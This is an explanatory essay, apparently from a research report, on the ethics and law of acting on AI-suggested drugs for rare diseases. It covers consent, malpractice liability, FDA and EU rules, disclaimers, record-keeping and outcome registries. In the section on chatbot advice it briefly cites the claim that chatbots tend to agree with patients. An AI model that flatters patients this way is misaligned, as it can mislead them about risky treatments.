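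A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 comes closer than most to covering AI drug suggestions. It requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The law might not cover a search that starts only from the name of a gene. An earlier California law requires a notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Under that law, a doctor who reads an AI's list and then talks to the family would not have to give the notice.

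Many patients don't know whether their doctors use AI. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Only 16% said a health care provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had, and 46% didn't know. In an American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices, though this includes 9% who weren't sure which uses applied. Much of that use may be paperwork, so the gap between the surveys doesn't show that doctors are hiding AI's role in treatment decisions.

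It is less clear what telling patients achieves. In a 2025 survey experiment at Duke University, patients slightly preferred messages written by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had written them. The experiment covered replies to routine questions, so it can't show how parents would react to an AI-suggested drug for their child. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports a debate between health care leaders on that question.

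One could object that the quality of the evidence matters more than its source. Allen and colleagues would judge AI tools by their risks and benefits, but they treat patients' consent to a tool as a separate question. If the objection is right, it matters a great deal to a family that only a cell test supports clonazepam, and little that software proposed it. Mentioning AI could even mislead them if they assume that a computer is infallible or useless.

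This is a good reason to spend most of the conversation on the evidence, but not to leave the AI out. The source of the suggestion still affects the doctor's estimate of the odds, and a family that learned about the AI later might wonder what else the doctor had left out. One sentence is usually enough, such as "A computer search suggested this drug, and we then tested it on her cells."

### Parents deciding for a child

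The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on people who can't consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. Read literally, this rule would exclude many AI suggestions, since a drug with a 10% chance of working isn't likely to benefit the child. Ethics committees can reasonably accept a smaller chance of benefit when the disease is serious, but they should say so openly. A placebo period may benefit the child, even though it doesn't treat her, by sparing her years on a useless drug.

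If a child can understand some of what the doctors propose, researchers must also ask for her agreement and should respect her refusal. Doing the same makes sense in ordinary care. A teenager whose intellectual disability keeps her from weighing risks and benefits may still be able to say that a drug makes her feel awful.

Parents may also find it hard to refuse a doctor they rely on. According to Polikoff, the Krauses stayed in regular contact with Whitney Thompson throughout Jorie's first year, and Thompson and Laura Lambert later asked them to consider enrolling her in BabyFORce. When the cell tests succeeded, Jorie's father recalled, "I don't know if I've ever seen researchers that giddy." There is no sign that anyone pressured the family, but excitement like this can spread to parents. Under the Declaration, somebody independent should seek consent for research when the participant depends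 on the doctor. Hospitals could do the same for AI suggestions by asking a genetic counsellor or a doctor from another department to lead the conversation.

### A dying patient with no alternative

"There is nothing else" usually means that no other treatment might cure the patient. She can still choose care that keeps her comfortable, and if she doesn't hear about it, she may feel she has to accept the drug. The doctor should say plainly that with a 10% chance of benefit, nine patients in ten would gain nothing, and that some might spend their last weeks in hospital because of side effects. Many patients will still want to try, which can be a reasonable choice.

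In an emergency, the conversation may have to be short, but the doctor still needs consent, even under the FDA's emergency process for expanded access. If the patient is too ill to decide, her representative should consider what she would have wanted. If she recovers enough to decide for herself, the doctor should ask her whether she wants to continue the treatment.

### Mistaking an experiment for proven care

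People who join trials often believe that every part of the trial is there to help them, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. Families may make this mistake even more easily when a doctor prescribes a drug untested for the patient's condition as ordinary care, because they collect a familiar medicine from a pharmacy and may never see a consent form. Lambert has described repurposing as matching patients with "existing drugs that we know are safe", which a parent could easily take to mean safe for their own child.

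Stunnenberg and colleagues say that a doctor who gives an experimental treatment as part of ordinary care must tell the patient that it is experimental. They also advise giving written information. The doctor can then ask the family to explain the plan in their own words. A parent who replies "this will fix the gene" hasn't yet understood the plan, even if she has signed the form.

### A patient who brings a chatbot's suggestion

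Doctors should expect more patients to arrive with a drug already in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT Health, which can connect to people's medical records, broadly available in the United States. Austria (2026) warns in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* that the tool's suggestions can sound complete even when the records behind them are incomplete. The article also describes Scott Winters, who is suing OpenAI and says an earlier version of the chatbot called a new symptom "not something dangerous" before he had a massive blood clot in the lungs.

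A chatbot's suggestion may be a good one, so the doctor should not dismiss it, but nor should they prescribe the drug just to please the patient. It helps to see the whole conversation, including what the patient asked and which records the chatbot could read. "Could this drug help my daughter?" is likely to get a more favourable answer than "What are the best arguments against this drug?" The doctor should also ask whether the patient has already started taking anything, then check the chatbot's sources and assess the drug in the same way as any other suggestion.

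When a patient asks for a drug that an AI suggested and the suggestion passes the checks, the doctor should still give the full explanation, because the patient may not understand the drug's risks. If the suggestion fails, the doctor should say which check it failed. Otherwise the patient may conclude that the doctor just dislikes AI, and look for the drug elsewhere.

### A model explanation

Suppose that an AI search has suggested clonazepam for a girl with Jorie's syndrome, that the drug has passed a test on her cells, and that no other child with the syndrome has taken it. Her doctor might tell her parents:

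> Nobody has tested this medicine in children with your daughter's condition. It came from a computer search, and in tests on some of her skin cells, it raised the level of the protein she is short of. That's encouraging, but it may not do the same in her brain, and extra protein may not help her. If ten children like her took it, our best guess is that between one and three would clearly benefit, but it could be none. Many children with seizures take this medicine, so we know its common side effects. It could make her sleepy, floppy or irritable. Her condition could make these problems worse, and there may be others we don't know about. She must not stop taking it suddenly. You can say no, or wait until we know more. She'll keep her therapy and we'll look after her just the same. If you say yes, we'd ask you to film her every week, starting a month before the first dose. Someone who doesn't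 know when each video was filmed will score them. If she isn't clearly better after three months, we'll slowly lower the dose and stop. The medicine is cheap, but your insurance may not cover it. We'd like to tell other doctors what happens, even if it doesn't work, but that's up to you. Could you tell me in your own words what you think might happen if she takes it?

The range comes from the earlier illustrative calculation, which gave a drug that had passed a laboratory test a 9% or 31% chance of working, depending on how many of the AI's top 40 drugs would help. The parents don't need the arithmetic, but the doctor should be able to show it if they ask, and should update the range as evidence comes in. A doctor treating the next child today would add that one girl improved within days of starting clonazepam, but that nobody can be sure the drug caused it.

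## Who is accountable for the decision and for its outcome?

Parents who agree to an untested drug accept that it may not work and may do harm, but their consent doesn't excuse careless mistakes. Suppose an AI system reverses one link in its reasoning and suggests a drug that lowers a protein the child already lacks. The analyst misses the error, the doctor prescribes the drug, the hospital approves the plan, and the child gets worse. All of them contributed to the harm, but under US law, responsibility would fall first on the doctor.

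### The treating physician

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and injured her as a result. The duty is to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do with the same resources.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who gets advice from AI. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The doctor is likely to be liable only in the two scenarios where they depart from standard care and the patient is injured, whether or not the AI recommended the departure. A doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, even if they ignored better advice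 from the AI.

They concluded that the "safest" way for doctors to use AI was to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Using AI only in this way would waste most of the value of a system that looks for drugs nobody has considered. Their later chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) takes much the same view of the law, although no US court had yet decided such a case. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

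The meaning of standard care is less clear when a disease has no treatment. For Jorie Kraus's syndrome, it would be therapy for her delays and treatment of problems such as seizures, with no drug for the syndrome itself. A doctor who offers only this is legally safe, but adding clonazepam departs from usual practice. US courts often protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession, but the first doctor to try a drug has no colleagues who already use it. The second could cite Mayo as a precedent, although it is only one hospital.

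A court would therefore probably look closely at how the doctor made the decision. A doctor who checked the dose, the interactions and the evidence for each link, and who asked an independent expert, has a reasonable defence even if the drug harmed the patient. In the wrong-direction example, the court might ask whether a competent doctor would have read the paper behind the faulty link and noticed the mistake. If the software cited no paper, the doctor may have been careless to rely on it at all.

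The patient may also struggle to prove that the drug caused her injury. In a US civil case, she usually has to show that this is more likely than not. About 40% of people with Jorie's syndrome have seizures anyway. Suppose that a drug raises this to 50%. Of every 50 treated children who have seizures, 40 would have had them without the drug, so the chance that the drug caused one particular child's seizures is

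10 / 50 = 20%.

Her case would probably fail unless other evidence, such as the timing, pointed to the drug. Yet the drug would have caused seizures in one in ten children who took it.

The most likely way for an AI suggestion to fail is that the drug doesn't work. There may then be no injury to sue over, so malpractice law gives a doctor little reason to find out whether a child is taking a useless drug.

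### How jurors judge a doctor who follows AI

When a US malpractice case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice.

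In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Higher ratings mean participants found the choice more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
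|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants were fairly tolerant of a doctor who gave five times the usual dose because an AI system had recommended it. In the first experiment they slightly preferred this doctor to one who rejected the recommendation, and in the second all three groups rated the two about equally. If the law worked as Price and colleagues describe, participants should have judged the doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose much more harshly.

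This is only mild reassurance for a doctor considering an AI suggestion for a rare disease. The system in the story was in routine use, and Tobia and colleagues told participants that it had all the necessary approvals. Few drug-suggestion systems meet either condition. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, who in a real trial might have explained why no careful doctor would give such a dose. And many malpractice cases are settled before a jury hears them.

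Using AI can also make a doctor seem more at fault. AJMC (2026) reports that people hold radiologists more liable for missing something on a scan after contradicting an AI system than after working without one. A doctor who runs a drug search and rejects every result also creates a record that a patient's lawyer could use. Price and colleagues think courts may one day expect doctors to follow AI advice, but not soon, because the respectable-minority rule also protects doctors who stick to older methods.

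### When is advisory software a medical device?

The doctor in the wrong-direction example may have had no realistic way to catch the error, but the developer built the system and could have tested it. In the United States, the developer's duties depend partly on whether the software is a medical device, because the FDA reviews many devices before companies can sell them.

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four conditions:

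- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

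A tool like mediKanren, which links each result to a paper, would probably meet these conditions if its developers offered it to doctors. According to CITI Program, prioritised lists of treatments typically meet the third condition. A score with no explanation would probably fail the fourth, because a doctor can't review the reasoning behind it.

Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that software that names only one drug still technically counts as a device, but that the FDA won't enforce its rules if the drug is the only clinically plausible option and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the policy's limits are unclear. When a disease has no treatment, an untested drug might count as the only plausible option, or specialists might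 not consider it plausible.

The guidance may also limit the evidence the software can use. Covington notes that a tool that helps write radiology reports can base a diagnosis only on "well-understood and accepted sources". If the FDA applied the same test to drug suggestions, one based on a single experiment in mouse cells might not pass.

The FDA does not regulate this software because a doctor can check it, so the doctor's check may be the only one it gets.

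A patient can still sue the developer under state law. She could argue that the developer was negligent, for example because it never tested whether its links pointed in the right direction. She could also argue that the software was a defective product, which wouldn't require proof of carelessness. But the *Research Handbook* chapter reports that most US courts have been reluctant to treat health software as a product, because they assume that the software only makes recommendations and that the doctor decides.

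FDA review would not necessarily protect the developer from such claims. The Supreme Court has ruled that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety, but that the easier and much more common clearance process does not. When Price and colleagues wrote their chapter, only three AI devices had gone through the more demanding process. Software that the FDA never reviews does not get this protection either.

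### Europe's new product liability rules

European patients will soon find it easier to sue developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. An injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could greatly help a family that can't locate the fault in a complex AI system.

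The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write them into national law by 9 December, and some will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafted laws, and the other twelve had not published a draft. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* gives 9 December as the planned start date in Germany. If a country misses the deadline, patients there may have to rely on the older national rules for a while, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies.

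It is unclear how far the directive covers drug suggestions, because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A program that searches a knowledge graph is clearly software, but a downloadable table of drug scores looks more like information. Courts will have to decide how to treat cases where the program runs as designed but a false statement in its answer causes harm.

The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which normally includes software from nonprofits. If a company builds a nonprofit's code into a commercial product, the company, not the nonprofit, is liable for the code's defects. But a business can't escape the rules merely by giving its software away.

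Even a developer covered by the directive won't have to pay just because a drug didn't work. Courts will ask whether the software was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, not whether it was effective. Software could well be defective if it recommends a drug with the opposite of the needed effect, but probably not if its suggestions are useless but harmless.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a second law, on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation. For now, a European patient who wants to show that a developer or hospital was careless depends on national law.

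Another approach is to compensate patients without asking who was at fault. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that doctors are very unlikely to catch most of an AI system's errors in daily practice, so it is a fiction to treat the system as only an adviser and hold doctors solely liable. Some EU countries already have schemes that pay people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. A similar scheme for AI would spare the parents in the wrong-direction example from having to sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer in turn. They would probably still have to show that the drug caused the harm, and the scheme would need some other way to make careless developers improve.

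### What does a "research only" disclaimer settle?

Every Cure states in a disclaimer that its drug scores are for research only, aren't medical advice, and need rigorous independent validation before any use in patients. It also gives no warranty that the scores are accurate.

In its disclaimer, Every Cure warns doctors that it hasn't vouched for any drug, so a doctor who prescribes on a score alone can't reasonably blame the charity for misleading them. The disclaimer also supports the argument that the scores aren't a medical device, because the legal definition depends on how the developer intends the software to be used.

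A developer's disclaimer does much less to settle who is accountable if a patient is injured. She may never have seen or agreed to it. The FDA can consider how a developer promotes and distributes a product, not only its stated intention. In Europe, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, but courts do consider the product's intended purpose and how the developer presents it. An honest disclaimer could therefore still help a developer whose tool really is for researchers.

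The disclaimer is more convincing if the developer acts consistently with it. On its page for patients, Every Cure says that it can't recommend treatments and advises people to consult their doctors. It also mentions two public scoring systems there, warning that they aren't for treatment advice, and says that it is developing a tool for exploring its own scores. A developer can easily foresee that some patients with no other options will look up their disease and take the name of the top-scoring drug to a doctor. Whatever the law requires, the developer should therefore show a drug's known dangers next to its score and say how often high-scoring drugs have turned out not to work.

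### Advice given straight to patients

Chatbots have made the developer's position harder to defend, because there may be no doctor between the software and the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) analyses this using the learned intermediary doctrine, a US rule that a drug maker fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass on what matters.

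When AI advises a doctor, Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may protect the AI developer in the same way. That reason for protection disappears if a chatbot advises a patient directly, and courts have held that a manufacturer must warn the patient when no doctor is involved. It is still unclear what kind of claim a patient could bring against a chatbot's developer. In May 2025, a federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a claim against a developer proceed on the basis that a chatbot can be a product, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. However, the case concerned a companion chatbot, not drug advice, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal.

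The doctrine may be a poor fit even when a doctor is involved, because it assumes that the doctor can judge the information better than the patient can. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* objects that when a language model invents a convincing chain of evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to notice. This objection is strong when a system gives only a conclusion, but weaker when it shows the passage behind each link, because the doctor can then read it. A developer that wants the doctor to bear the responsibility should at least have to supply what the doctor needs to check the evidence.

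Etkin and Joralemon also argue that doctors may have a duty to ask patients about AI advice. The standard in malpractice law is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and a careful doctor takes account of common, foreseeable risks. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5% of 2,406 US adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of it.

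US hospitals already expect doctors to ask what a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. This question would reveal a drug she had started on a chatbot's advice, but it could miss a drug she was thinking of starting, one she had stopped, or a diagnosis she had come to believe. Etkin and Joralemon therefore suggest asking every patient whether she has used a chatbot for advice about her medicines or symptoms. Patients may not volunteer this. In one survey, 29% of US doctors said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed most of their patients used it.

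Etkin and Joralemon argue that a chatbot's advice differs from the advice patients have brought from websites and friends for decades because it is personal, sounds like a doctor's, and tends to agree with the patient. This is their reply to the objection that the older kind of advice created no new duty for doctors. They are probably right that it is worthwhile for doctors to ask about chatbot advice, particularly when a family has been searching for a treatment for years. But a legal duty to ask could shift blame unfairly. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the doctor forgets to ask about it, the doctor shouldn't become the main person to sue.

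### Is a chatbot's suggestion a form of promotion?

A drug company can't advertise clonazepam to parents as a treatment for Jorie's syndrome, but a chatbot can recommend it to them. Both can reach huge numbers of people, both can be persuasive, and with either one the patient may hear the claim without the evidence against it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* reports that the share of AI answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

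In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) put 14,300 artificial questions about 35 drugs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024. His software found off-label recommendations in 15.4% of the answers. Today's models may behave quite differently. The figure also doesn't measure bad advice, since the examples include citalopram, which many doctors prescribe for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

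A general chatbot's answer differs from drug promotion because the patient asked the question and the chatbot's developer usually earns nothing from the drug, whereas a drug company earns money from each extra prescription. Lopez-Martinez suggests filtering answers to keep them strictly within approved labels. That would stop a chatbot from giving a parent the true and useful information that methotrexate is a recognised treatment for juvenile dermatomyositis. It would be better to require the chatbot to explain how strong the evidence is.

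A chatbot's recommendation is much closer to a drug company's promotion when the seller of the drug runs the chatbot. Lopez-Martinez, who works at Amazon, tested a shopping assistant that answers customers' questions about products. If an online pharmacy's assistant recommends an untested use of a drug the pharmacy sells, the pharmacy has the same motive as a drug company, and regulators have good reason to treat the recommendation as promotion.

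### What the hospital should approve and record

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. Many US doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. The team at Mayo ran the search, tested the drug on Jorie's cells and treated her, so the hospital would probably have been liable for a careless mistake at any of these steps.

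A hospital may also be directly liable for choosing a bad AI system. US hospitals must take reasonable care to check that their doctors are competent, when they join and periodically afterwards. Price and colleagues suggest that courts might extend this duty to AI, though they doubt courts would make a hospital supervise every recommendation as it is made. In a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico court worried that making hospitals investigate medical products could cost a lot and add little to safety.

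That worry is partly justified here, since no hospital can check millions of statements in a knowledge graph. But a hospital can ask the developer how the system performed on diseases without known treatments, decide who may use it, and require a second person to check each suggestion. It can also review its own patients' outcomes every year and whenever the developer changes the system. Before signing a contract, it should find out who pays if the system causes harm. Medical Economics (2025) warns that such contracts can shift liability long before a case reaches court. Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes.

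None of this is much use if nobody can reconstruct how the hospital chose a drug. Developers update their systems and retire old versions, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. The hospital therefore needs to save the following at the time:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Its name and version, and the date its data ends |
| Search | The date, who ran it, the exact query, and which patient data they entered |
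| Results | The full list with any scores, including the drugs nobody chose |
| Sources | The paper and passage behind each link, who read it, and when |
| Reasons | Why the doctor accepted this drug and rejected the others, including checks on direction, dose and safety |
| Agreement | Who approved the plan, who disagreed, and what the patient or parents agreed to |
| Outcome | The expected benefit, the stopping rule, and what actually happened |

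The person checking the sources should read the original papers, not just the AI's summary. Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, point out that a real paper may not support the claim attached to it, and that a summary can turn "may be considered" into "is recommended". They also advise checking that the source concerns the right form of the drug and the right kind of patient, and that the summary hasn't left out a contraindication.

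The reasons are the most important part of the record. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that the system made it. A doctor could meet this standard by writing that the drug raised the missing protein in the patient's cells at a concentration a normal dose can reach, but not by writing that the AI ranked the drug first.

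Some doctors may fear that a detailed record will help a patient sue them, and it could if it shows that they ignored a warning. But when there is no usual treatment to compare with, a record of careful reasoning may be a doctor's best defence. The record would also help to establish who was responsible for what. In the wrong-direction example, the saved results would show whether the system reversed the link or the analyst misread it.

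### Who is responsible for learning from the outcome?

Lawsuits deal with injuries one at a time, usually years later. Other patients need to know much sooner whether a drug is harming people or not working, but US doctors who prescribe off-label generally don't have to report either outcome.

Sharing reports is especially important for rare diseases. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 20, and 60 hospitals each treat one patient, about three patients will be harmed. No hospital will see more than one case, and those that see one may blame the disease. A registry that collected all 60 outcomes would have an 81% chance of receiving at least two reports of the same harm, which is enough to prompt a closer look.

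CURE ID, the FDA and NIH website for off-label cases, could serve this purpose, but few people report to it. Even if all of its roughly 1,500 reports came from a single year, they would cover only about one in 100,000 of the off-label uses in the 2001 survey of US doctors. Most of those uses were routine and didn't need a report, but 1,500 is still very few for a service meant to gather experience from the whole profession.

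Reporting takes time and brings the doctor no benefit. The reports also carry limited weight. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tiptoes Further Into Off-Label Use Discussions With CURE ID App* describes them as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence for regulatory decisions. CURE ID gets most of its cases from electronic health records rather than doctors' reports. Health records could also be used to track AI suggestions, but only if they show that an AI system suggested the drug and what happened afterwards.

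Voluntary reports also favour successes, for the same reasons that published cases do. On its page for patients, Every Cure invites people to share their stories if they have "personally benefited" from a repurposed medicine, but it doesn't invite stories from people whose drug failed. That is understandable for a charity that needs donations, but its researchers could learn at least as much from those people.

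A registry could avoid much of this bias by listing each patient before the first dose, when nobody knows the outcome. If no result appeared later, other doctors would know that one was missing. The registry could also show fairly quickly when a system was performing badly. If none of the first 30 patients benefited, the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's success rate would be about 3/30, or 10%, provided the patients were typical.

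The treating physician knows what happened to the patient, but has the least time and sees the fewest cases. The developer may know about many suggestions but not how any of them turned out. The most workable arrangement is probably for the hospital to register the treatment when it approves the plan and report the result when it reviews the plan, and for the developer to publish the totals, including the failures. Agencies that fund these systems, such as ARPA-H, could make this a condition of their grants.
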